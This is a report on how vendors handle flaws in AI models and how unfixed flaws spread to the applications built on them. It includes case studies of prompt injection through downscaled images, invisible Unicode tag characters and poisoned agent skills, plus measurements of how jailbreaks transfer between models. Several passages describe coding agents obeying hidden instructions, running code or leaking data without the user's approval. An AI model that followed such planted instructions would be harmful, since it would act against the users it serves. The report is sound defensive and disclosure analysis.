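# Who fixes a flaw in an AI model: how vendors respond to reports, and why unfixed behaviour reaches the applications built on the model

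## What a model-level flaw is and how a report is handled

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A few model providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable models and sell access to them. Thousands of other firms build products on these models, such as email assistants, coding tools and customer-service chatbots. Most of these application builders never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for requests between programs.

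A fault in one model can therefore turn up in every product that uses it, and people who work on the problem disagree about who should deal with it. Some want the provider to repair the model. Others think certain faults are lasting properties of the technology that application builders have to design around. Still others would split the responsibility and set up a common system for reporting faults.

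### One request through an email assistant

Suppose a woman opens a long email from her travel agent and clicks "Summarise". The assistant's software puts together a bundle of text. The builder's instructions come first, and might call for a polite summary in a few sentences and a calendar entry if the email mentions a date. Her request and the full text of the email follow. The bundle also lists tools, which are actions the model can request from the application, such as creating a calendar entry or sending a reply.

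The builder wrote the instructions and can change them the same afternoon. The builder also decides how much of the email the model receives, which tools it can use, and whether the email passes through an input filter (a rule or a second model that checks text before it reaches the main model). The builder does not control the email itself, which the travel agent wrote. Anyone who knows the woman's address could have sent her a different one.

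Once the bundle reaches the API, the provider's servers check the builder's account, add markers that separate the instructions from the rest, and pass everything to the tokenizer. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. The model works only on those numbers. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Many providers also run their own filters on the incoming text, the outgoing text or both.

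The builder can choose among the provider's models, can often stay for a time on a pinned version (a fixed release that an application keeps using after newer ones appear), and may be able to adjust some of the filters. It cannot change the tokenizer or the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that result from training. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, a builder who hosts a copy can retrain it, but the company that released the model cannot change that copy.

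The model returns more text. If the text is a summary, the application displays it, and the builder decides how, for instance whether links in it are clickable. If it is a tool call, such as a short structured request for a calendar entry on 14 March, nothing happens until the application's own code carries it out. The builder can write that code to refuse some requests or ask the woman first. The application layer is everything the builder controls, including the instructions, input filters, tools, permissions and display. Containment means limiting what an application can do even when its model goes wrong.

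### Flaws, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A model-level flaw is an exploitable behaviour that comes from the model, its tokenizer or its API, not from one application's code. For example, if a rare word makes a model stop in the middle of its answer, anyone who puts that word in an email can cut short the summary in every assistant built on that model, even though the builders made no programming error. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses "flaw" more broadly, for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, including biased output that no attacker exploits.

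In a jailbreak, a user deliberately gets a model to break its provider's rules. For example, if a provider has trained its model not to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking it to talk like a foul-mouthed pirate. This counts as a jailbreak even though it is hardly dangerous.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them without the user's knowledge. For example, a newsletter might contain an instruction for any AI system that summarises it to finish with a fact about penguins. A subscriber who clicks "Summarise" would then see the fact in the summary without knowing why it was there.

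How much harm a prompt injection can do depends heavily on the application. If the model has no tools, the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but if it can search the mailbox and send messages, a planted instruction could lead to a leak. Cattell and colleagues would likewise classify reports of prompt injection according to context. They say a basic chatbot might not be vulnerable at all, while a more complex one needs protective measures, especially if it can access email or a calendar.

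Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and other text together. Databases have a comparable problem, where text typed into a web form can end up running as a command. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model instead receives the builder's instructions, the woman's request and the travel agent's email as a single sequence of tokens, and runs the same calculation over all of them. The provider's markers show where each portion begins, but they are tokens too. Providers train their models to give the builder's instructions more weight than text in an email, but this produces a strong tendency with exceptions rather than a fixed rule like the database's.

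Telling the model to ignore every instruction in the email would not work either, because the woman wants the summary to mention instructions such as "Please confirm by Friday." The model has to understand such sentences without acting on them, and that distinction depends on context rather than on any feature of the text that a program could check for.

### How software vendors handle a report

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately and publishes it after the vendor has had an agreed time to act, a procedure called coordinated disclosure. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, lays out the steps for vendors. A vendor first publishes a policy in which it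 explains where to send reports and what testing it allows, and promises not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. When a report arrives, normally with a demonstration of the flaw, the vendor acknowledges it within a few working days.

Staff then triage the report, judging whether it describes a real risk and how urgent it is. CISA and its partners warn vendors not to assume at this stage that customers have put the recommended protections in place. This warning applies directly to any provider inclined to leave a flaw to the application layer. A vendor may also decide not to fix the flaw. Before its latest policy change, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, published the details when a vendor made that decision. Project Zero (2019) reasoned that once a vendor declines to act on a report, the flaw becomes an ordinary bug, which people are generally free to discuss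 in public.

If the vendor accepts the report, both sides keep the details confidential under an embargo while the vendor develops a fix, or a mitigation such as a changed setting. Ideally, the vendor lets the researcher test it. The vendor should also look for other flaws of the same class. It then publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, its severity and what customers need to do. CISA and its partners advise vendors against silent fixes, which are included in an update without any mention of the flaw, because customers are much less likely to install them. A coordinating body can act as a go-between if the researcher and vendor need one. French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA has hosted the main US system for this since 17 September 2026.

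The advisory usually carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The number and its public record help the vendor, its customers and the makers of security tools confirm that they mean the same flaw. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, issue the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A vendor generally gets the first chance to number flaws in its own products, but it cannot block a number permanently. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a number or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, has someone else assign the number. A flaw can receive a number before a fix exists.

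The CVE Program does not exempt AI products, since the type of technology may not be the sole basis for deciding whether a flaw qualifies. But it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique does not normally count. A provider could exclude many jailbreaks on this basis by arguing that no filter catches everything. The exclusion does not apply if the technique is fundamentally ineffective, so a researcher whose jailbreak succeeds often enough could argue that it should count. Providers also apply their own rules on what counts as a vulnerability.

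### How long the embargo lasts

Deadlines come mostly from the people who send the reports. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures between researchers and vendors for many years. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers 45 days a tough target for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also rejects open-ended secrecy, because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication tend to publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

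The other common disclosure deadline is 90 days, which Project Zero did much to establish. Until 13 November 2026, if a vendor fixed a flaw in time, Project Zero withheld the details for up to 30 more days while users installed the patch. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) explains that the team dropped the extra month because AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after the patch protects nobody. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the details now come out on day 90 even if the vendor patched the flaw on day 47. Three days after that change, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also announced shorter periods, arguing that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

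| Who reports | Normal period | Announced change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – | May publish earlier |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days if severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days |

All of them allow exceptions, for example where a repair means changing a technical standard or where early publication would do widespread harm. Anthropic's periods apply to flaws it reports to other vendors and maintainers, not to reports from outsiders about Claude. A deadline of this kind puts pressure on the vendor, because the reporter has committed to publish on that day, but it does not oblige the vendor to repair anything.

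### Where models strain the process

This procedure was developed for program code. It assumes that the fault can be located, that the fix can be verified, and that one vendor owns the faulty part.

A vulnerability in a conventional program can usually be traced to particular lines of code, which a programmer can rewrite. Providers can patch flaws in the tokenizer and the API this way. A behaviour that the model learned in training cannot be traced to particular lines, because it arises from parameters that also shape the model's other answers. Cattell and colleagues list the possible remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose, all of which are far larger undertakings than a patch. They say triage is difficult too, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A repeatable method of getting past a spam filter is worth reporting and a single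 missed message is not, but many cases fall in between. An older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that patches to machine learning systems often closed a hole only partly and reduced performance, and that responsibility would shift from vendors towards users. The analysis covered machine learning in general, so it is weak evidence of what providers can repair today.

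Verifying a fix is harder because the same input can produce different answers. If a planted instruction works once in a hundred attempts, a tester who tries it twenty times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work, even if the provider has changed nothing. Ruling out a 1 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success, and those cover only one wording of the attack. Outsiders also cannot see inside the service, so when an attack stops working, the cause may be a retrained model, a new filter that recognises the reported example, or luck. Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot tell which version they are dealing with, and that a fault absent from one version may return in the next. They propose keeping the evidence from each accepted report and rerunning it periodically. Silvanovich writes that even with ordinary software,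 Project Zero often had to go back and forth with vendors over whether a bug was fixed, particularly in code that vendors do not ship to users. Vendors do not ship hosted models to users either. Project Zero's publication date no longer depends on whether a bug has been fixed.

Responsibility for fixing a flaw was never quite as simple as the standard procedure implies. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap" in products such as phones, where a chip supplier has a fix ready but manufacturers have not yet included it in their own updates. Hosted models ease this problem because a provider can change the model for many applications at once. But with prompt injection, the provider and the application's builder could each plausibly call the flaw the other's, since the provider supplies a model that may follow instructions in an email, and the builder supplies the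 email and the tool that acts on the result.

The CVE Program has a rule for products that rely on another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, a single number covers them all. A recent case appears to be the first kind. *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes file names that Apple's file system treats as identical but several other companies' programs treated as different. Multiple vendors assigned CVE numbers and issued patches, which they could do because the faulty comparison was in their own code. The builder of an email assistant is in the same position only if containment in the application layer can make the model safe to use, and providers and their critics disagree about whether it can.

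## How an unrepaired flaw reaches the applications built on a model

The builder of an email assistant can get a model from the company that trained it, from a cloud company that resells access, or by downloading the model's files. The builder may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. If the original model has a flaw, assistants built in any of these ways are likely to start out with it, but a later repair reaches only some of them.

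| How the application gets its model | What comes with it | What has to happen after the provider repairs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's API, latest version | Parameters, tokenizer, API and the provider's filters | Nothing; the repair arrives by itself |
| Provider's API, pinned version | The same, with the parameters frozen | The builder moves to a newer version |
| Cloud company | Parameters and tokenizer, often behind the cloud company's own API and filters | The cloud company offers the repaired version |
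| Fine-tuned model | The base model's parameters, somewhat altered | Someone repeats the fine-tuning on the repaired model |
| Downloaded copy | Parameters, tokenizer and the code that loads them | Whoever runs the copy replaces it |

### Hosted models and resale

Many applications request the latest version of a hosted model, so a flaw in that version reaches all of them on the same day, and one repair by the provider fixes it for all of them. This is most consistently true of flaws in the tokenizer and the API, because every request passes through them. A behaviour that the model learned in training varies more between applications, because the model's answer depends on all the text it receives. A planted instruction that usually works in one assistant might rarely work in another whose builder wrote different instructions.

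The provider's filters make a difference too. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) catalogued 41 patterns of risky behaviour and tested most of them on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3.2, using each provider's default settings. Similar weaknesses recurred, but the same test could have different outcomes depending on the provider. Schwarz thinks this fits with differences in how the services process input and in their safety filters.

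A cloud company that resells a model sets its own date for withdrawing it. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Change Radar, a service that tracks retirement notices, reports in *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* that Microsoft was due to retire standard Azure deployments of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades starting three weeks earlier, and other types of deployment on 1 October. OpenAI itself sells versions of GPT-4o until January 2027. A flaw peculiar to that model could therefore disappear from an application on Azure months before it disappears from an identical one that calls OpenAI directly.

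A provider also builds its own applications on the models it supplies to others, but some flaws in those applications don't come from the model. In June 2025 the security firm Tracebit told Google that Gemini CLI, a command-line coding assistant, could run commands and send out data without showing the user those commands. SC Media reported that Google fixed this four weeks later with a new release of the tool. The fault was in the tool's own code, so the builders of other Gemini applications did not need to install anything.

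### Pinned versions

Developers pin their applications to one version of a model because they have tested on it and a newer one may behave differently. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. Until they switch, their applications keep the old version's flaws. Two versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024, remain on sale until 14 January 2027, so an application could run on the older one for almost two and a half years. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI and keep using a version after its shutdown date.

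A provider can force applications off a flawed version by retiring it early. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, with no reason listed in its schedule. A provider can also put a new filter in front of a pinned version, since pinning freezes the model's parameters but not the service around them.

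Customers with fine-tuned models have fewer options. OpenAI shuts these models down together with their base model, while Microsoft gives them a separate schedule on Azure. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. A company whose product still runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4o will then have to rewrite the product around a standard model or fine-tune a newer model elsewhere.

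### The image-scaling flaw

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes a flaw in the software around the model. Many products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits made pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable text once shrunk. The user sees the full-size picture, but the model receives the smaller one, and its text can carry a prompt injection.

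This is possible because the software calculates each pixel of the small image from several pixels of the large one, giving some more weight than others. An attacker can change the pixels with the most weight to control the small image while leaving the large one looking much the same. Researchers had used this trick for years against older image-recognition systems.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on six products and interfaces:

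- Gemini CLI
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's API
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

The flaw spread this widely because shrinking images is common and most software does it by one of three standard methods, which developers take from a few widely used libraries. The libraries differ in detail, so a picture made to attack one product would not necessarily have worked on another. Trail of Bits had to send each product a set of test patterns to work out which method it used, and then choose an attack to match.

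The firm recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model will receive. Only whoever runs the shrinking step can follow this advice properly. If the shrinking happens behind the API, a builder may not know about it, but could still refuse large images or shrink them first by its own method.

Later work has made the attack more effective, at least under favourable conditions. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) adjusts each picture in response to the target model's answers and reports success in 84.5 per cent of cases, against 32.1 per cent for pictures that stayed the same. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one set of pictures works on several providers' models. The team generated 300 pictures, guided only by an open model from the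 Qwen family, and showed them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden text in a 64-pixel-wide version of the picture but not in the 512-pixel-wide original.

When the smaller version was 64 pixels wide, the attack succeeded 58.75 per cent of the time on average, with all four models between 54 and 63 per cent. The average dropped to 17.68 per cent at 128 pixels and 5.60 per cent at 336 pixels. Zhao and colleagues chose 64 pixels as a stress test and did the shrinking themselves, so we cannot infer from their figures how often the attack would work on a product that shrinks images less drastically.

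They also tested defences on a smaller Qwen model. Blurring or recompressing the pictures made practically no difference: the attack still succeeded 67 to 69 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent without these defences. A detector that compares a picture at several sizes cut the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent without rejecting any of 70 harmless pictures.

### Fine-tuned models and downloaded copies

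Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it might remove some of the base model's flaws by accident. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how often jailbreaks survive fine-tuning. They took eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and fine-tuned each on five tasks, including mathematics and programming. They then wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without querying the fine-tuned target model.

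When Tan and colleagues used a standard method on the base model alone, 9 to 40 per cent of the jailbreaks worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned versions, depending on the model family. They then designed a method to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning, using other fine-tuned versions of the same base model as a guide, and 63 to 89 per cent worked on both. Further training on human preferences, which providers use to make models safer, lowered the rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points. Compressing the models to run on cheaper hardware changed it by no more than 6 points in either direction.

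Tan and colleagues attribute this to the model's representations, the patterns of numbers it uses internally to encode text. Fine-tuning seems to preserve most of them. For one Llama model, a simple classifier using only the base model's representations predicted with roughly 75 per cent accuracy which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version it had never encountered.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone does not get rid of jailbreaks, but the models were small by today's standards and the experiment did not cover prompt injection. Sharing a base model explains only part of the result, since jailbreaks made on an unrelated base model often worked in more than 60 per cent of cases. A company that fine-tunes a model can make such attacks less effective. Tan and colleagues secretly rearranged the base model's parameters before fine-tuning, without changing its answers, and the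 success rate of their own attack fell to between 18 and 31 per cent on the four models they tried.

Flaws in a downloaded model can also come from the files used with its parameters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizers, loading scripts and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour). As with the parameters, corrected files reach only the people who download them again.

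*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how widely people use models with known problems. The study started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. It found references to 3,757 of them in the public code of more than 5,000 projects. It also found 419 fine-tuned descendants and more than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face itself. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants.

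These figures concern a different kind of flaw from most in this report. The database flags deliberately planted backdoors and files that could run hidden code when someone loads or uses the model, whereas a jailbreak exploits ordinary behaviour. A reference to a model in a project's code also does not prove that anyone runs the model. Still, the figures suggest that a public warning is not enough to make people replace their copies. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 program files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from or whether it was safe.

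### Whether one attack works on several providers' models

The examples so far, apart from the image-scaling flaw, involve copies and relatives of one model. If the same attack also works on models that different companies trained separately, a builder cannot avoid it just by changing provider. CERT/CC described such jailbreaks in a 2025 note about several companies' services.

The most detailed measurements come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models by planting instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and then gave the user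 an answer that did not reveal it. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 25 to 64 per cent of the time on weaker models, but only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

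These rates probably overstate how well attacks transfer in practice. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others before the rerun. They also knew the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker often would not. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. However, many attacks failed even when the researchers repeated them on the model where the attacks had first succeeded, so a single failed rerun does not prove that a model is immune.

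The rerun also suggests how much protection a builder can lose by staying on an old version. The attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks came from people who had been attacking the older one, but these made up at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks, too few to account for the gap.

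Models from the same provider tend to fail in similar ways. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Related models, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shared many weaknesses. One attack template worked for 45 to 58 per cent of the target behaviours on three Gemini models and for 33 per cent on models from Cohere and Meta. A builder who moves to a newer model from the same company may therefore keep more of the old flaws than one who switches to another company's model.

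Researchers have proposed several reasons why separately trained models share weaknesses, including overlap in their training text and similarities in how developers teach them to follow instructions. Dziemian and colleagues favour the second explanation for the attacks that worked most widely, but their competition could not test it because they had no control over how the models were trained.

A third explanation is that models end up with similar representations, whatever the reason. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. They compared two models' representations by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together. Among the 380 pairings,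 when two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar models shared jailbreaks too, so similarity is not the only cause.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, using three pairs from different families. The representations within each pair became more similar, and jailbreaks written for the imitator became more effective on the model it imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also links the explanations, since in this case shared training data produced the shared representations. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributes to the weaknesses commercial models share.

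### Exposure and harm

An application is exposed if an attacker can trigger the flawed behaviour in it. Whether this does any harm depends on what data the model can reach and where it can send that data. If the email assistant can search the mailbox but cannot send anything out, it might follow a planted instruction to find a password and put it in the summary, where only the woman would read it. If it can also send messages, the same mistake could deliver the password to the attacker.

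The results of Zhao and colleagues show that an application can be exposed to a flaw far more often than it causes harm. They put their pictures on web pages and had two AI agents browse them. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67 per cent of cases but took a harmful action in only 4 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33 and 3.67 per cent. The new pictures did not cause all of the harmful actions, since the baseline rates were 2.33 and 1.67 per cent.

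Trail of Bits, by contrast, used the same kind of flaw to steal data. It connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default settings for that connection let the model use Zapier's tools without asking the user. After the user uploaded a prepared picture, the model emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. AllMind AI, a financial news service, says in a brief summary that Google acknowledged the research but did not consider this a vulnerability in the product's default configuration, because a user would first have to switch off a safeguard. Both accounts may be accurate, since the risky default belonged to the Zapier connection and not to Gemini CLI itself. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the theft, even with the image-scaling flaw unfixed.

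An application can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. Schneier, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes an attack in which a planted instruction told an AI system to search a Google Drive account for access keys and add them to the web address of an image. When the application tried to display the image, it sent the keys to the attacker's server. Google says that EchoLeak, a known attack of this type, does not apply to Gemini because Gemini does not display images from external addresses. This protection works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Builders can also limit the damage if credentials are stolen. Willison (2025) recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

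A flaw exposes every application built on a model if it is in a part that every request passes through, such as the tokenizer, if all the applications use an affected version, and if an attacker can get text to each of them. The last condition is easy to meet for jailbreaks in a public chatbot, but an application that reads only its owner's notes may never encounter a prompt injection.

The claim is overstated if it means that the same attack works equally well, or does the same damage, everywhere. Schneier writes that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", and the competition results support this to the extent that no model resisted every attempt. A low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But even a successful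 attack would achieve little against an assistant that has no private data to reveal and no way to act on anyone's behalf.

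## Invisible instructions: one flaw followed from first report to later products

Some language models can read text that does not appear on a person's screen, and may follow instructions in it. This flaw has been public since January 2024, and companies have responded to it very differently. OpenAI stopped it for everyone who builds on its models. Google accepted a report about it in February 2024, but 21 months later its newest model read hidden text better than its earlier models did, and was running in a product launched after the report.

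### Text that people cannot see

Software stores nearly all text using Unicode, a standard that gives every letter, digit, symbol and emoji its own number. The capital letter A, for example, is U+0041. Unicode also has a block of tag characters that correspond to the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. The tag character for A is U+E0041. The block's designers meant it for labelling the language of a text. That use has almost died out, and today the only routine use of the characters is to form three emoji, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

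Tag characters have no visible shape. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* quotes the Unicode standard, under which a program that does not support these characters shows nothing for them and leaves the characters on either side unchanged. A whole sentence in tag characters can therefore sit in the middle of an email without leaving a gap, and it is included whenever software copies or forwards the text.

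The model's tokenizer receives the stored text, including the tag characters. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, thinks models can interpret these characters because some appeared in their training text. If the travel agent's email contained a sentence in tag characters, the woman would see an ordinary message, but her assistant's model would also receive the hidden sentence. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tag characters mirror.

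Hiding an instruction is dangerous because people can easily miss it, not because it makes the instruction more powerful. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* rates hidden instructions as less severe than letting a model use tools without the user's approval. A programmer who reviews a file, or a user who approves an agent's next step, checks text that seems not to contain the instruction. Models can also write tag characters, so a harmless-looking answer might carry private data to wherever the user pastes it. For both reasons, Rehberger was already advising application builders in January 2024 to filter what goes into the model and what comes out.

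### From ChatGPT to Gemini

Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* dates the discovery to 11 January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on ChatGPT. A hidden instruction in the simple text he pasted in caused ChatGPT to create an image with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Rehberger's conference slides from that spring, Embrace The Red's *New Important Instructions*, already list the flaw as fixed by OpenAI. According to the slides, Rehberger had also told Anthropic about the flaw, but Anthropic did not, or did not yet, see a security risk.

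Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on 22 February 2024. Google accepted it as a valid bug and told the product team, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. The flaw mattered less then because Gemini models were less capable. With Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, the models began to follow hidden instructions frequently. As they became more capable, they apparently also got better at reading tag characters, so the flaw came to matter more without anyone introducing a new fault. In mid-2025, SWE-1, the coding tool Windsurf's own model, seemed to be at an earlier stage of the same development. As far as Embrace The Red could tell, it detected the characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions.

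A provider that triages such a report by its current model may reasonably give it a low priority, but the flaw can become much more serious in the next model without anyone filing a new report.

### Three coding tools in 2025

Coding agents are a natural target for hidden instructions because they read text written by strangers and can often run commands. In May and June 2025, Rehberger reported the problem to the makers of three such agents.

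Google learned of the flaw in Jules, its own coding agent, on 26 May. In Rehberger's demonstration, a developer asks Jules to work on a GitHub issue, which is a public description of a bug or a task. The issue asked for a harmless comment in the code, but it also contained invisible text telling Jules to add an extra function, then compile and run the program. Jules drew up a plan and, without anyone approving it, did everything the hidden text asked. An attentive user could have spotted the extra function in the plan, but not in the issue.

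Google later let developers assign an issue to Jules by labelling it. When Rehberger tried this on 15 August, Jules copied the full text of the issue, including the hidden characters, which it did not display. Google had asked to see the write-up before publication. Rehberger sent it a week ahead but had heard nothing about a fix by the time it was published. By then Jules had left its test phase and was generally available.

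Rehberger reported the flaw to Windsurf's makers on 30 May, and they acknowledged the report within days. They answered none of his later questions, so he published. Windsurf then told him it was looking into fixes for this and the other flaws he had reported.

The third tool was Amp, made by the software company Sourcegraph. A hidden instruction could make the agent find a secret access key on the developer's computer and send it to an outside website. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that Sourcegraph quickly addressed the report of 14 June, apparently by removing tag characters from the input. Rehberger did not know which model Amp used and guessed that it was Claude or Gemini. The repair did not depend on the model, since Sourcegraph could clean the text before any model received it.

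### Google's answer to FireTail

On 18 September 2025, the security company FireTail reported ASCII smuggling in Gemini to Google. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* says that FireTail got a "no action" response and then went public. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's explanation that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) took this to mean that Google was leaving the problem to its users.

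FireTail's main example was a calendar invitation. In vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which reproduces part of the research, the calendar displayed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini told the user the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also replace the description, the link and the organiser's name. Gemini read the invitation as soon as it was in the calendar, even if the user had not accepted it.

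Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful, which fits this example. Gemini passes on false information, and the harm comes when the user believes it or clicks the link. An attacker could also put a false name or a bad link in the visible text of an invitation, but the user would then see the same text as Gemini and might find it odd. Removing the tag characters would have given the user a chance to notice the deception, so Google's claim that a fix would not help is hard to accept in full.

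Google's answer fits the coding tools much less well. In the Jules demonstration, the agent ran the extra code itself, without anyone persuading the developer to run it. Google had accepted the underlying behaviour as a bug 19 months before FireTail's report, and had received the Jules demonstration four months before that report.

### Antigravity and agent skills

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI agents. It was based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger looked for the flaws reported to Windsurf in May, and Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that they were still present in Antigravity.

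Antigravity had one weakness from the model and another from the application. Rehberger called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at interpreting hidden instructions, and Google had still not dealt with this in the model or the API. The application's default setting let the AI decide whether a command was safe to run without asking the developer. Together, these weaknesses allowed invisible text in a source file, or in a ticket the agent fetched from a project-management service, to make Antigravity download and run a program. Developers could change the default setting and approve each command themselves.

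This time, after researchers began sending in reports, Google published a list of Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

Three months later, Rehberger tried the technique on skills, which are files of instructions that teach an AI agent how to do a job. People share them publicly, and a cautious user might read one before installing it. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how Rehberger added an invisible instruction to a skill on good security practice from OpenAI's collection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the instruction and ran a command from the internet. Rehberger had set Claude Code to run commands without asking for approval, which made the demonstration easier.

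On 10 February 2026, about a week after the first attempts, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. Rehberger could not tell whether Anthropic had added a lasting protection or the change was accidental. Skills on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, had no such protection at the time.

### Who repaired what, and the position in late 2026

Rehberger says all the major model vendors have known about the flaw for a long time, most since about spring 2024. Those that acted did so at different points between the text and the model, and the point they chose determined how many people benefited.

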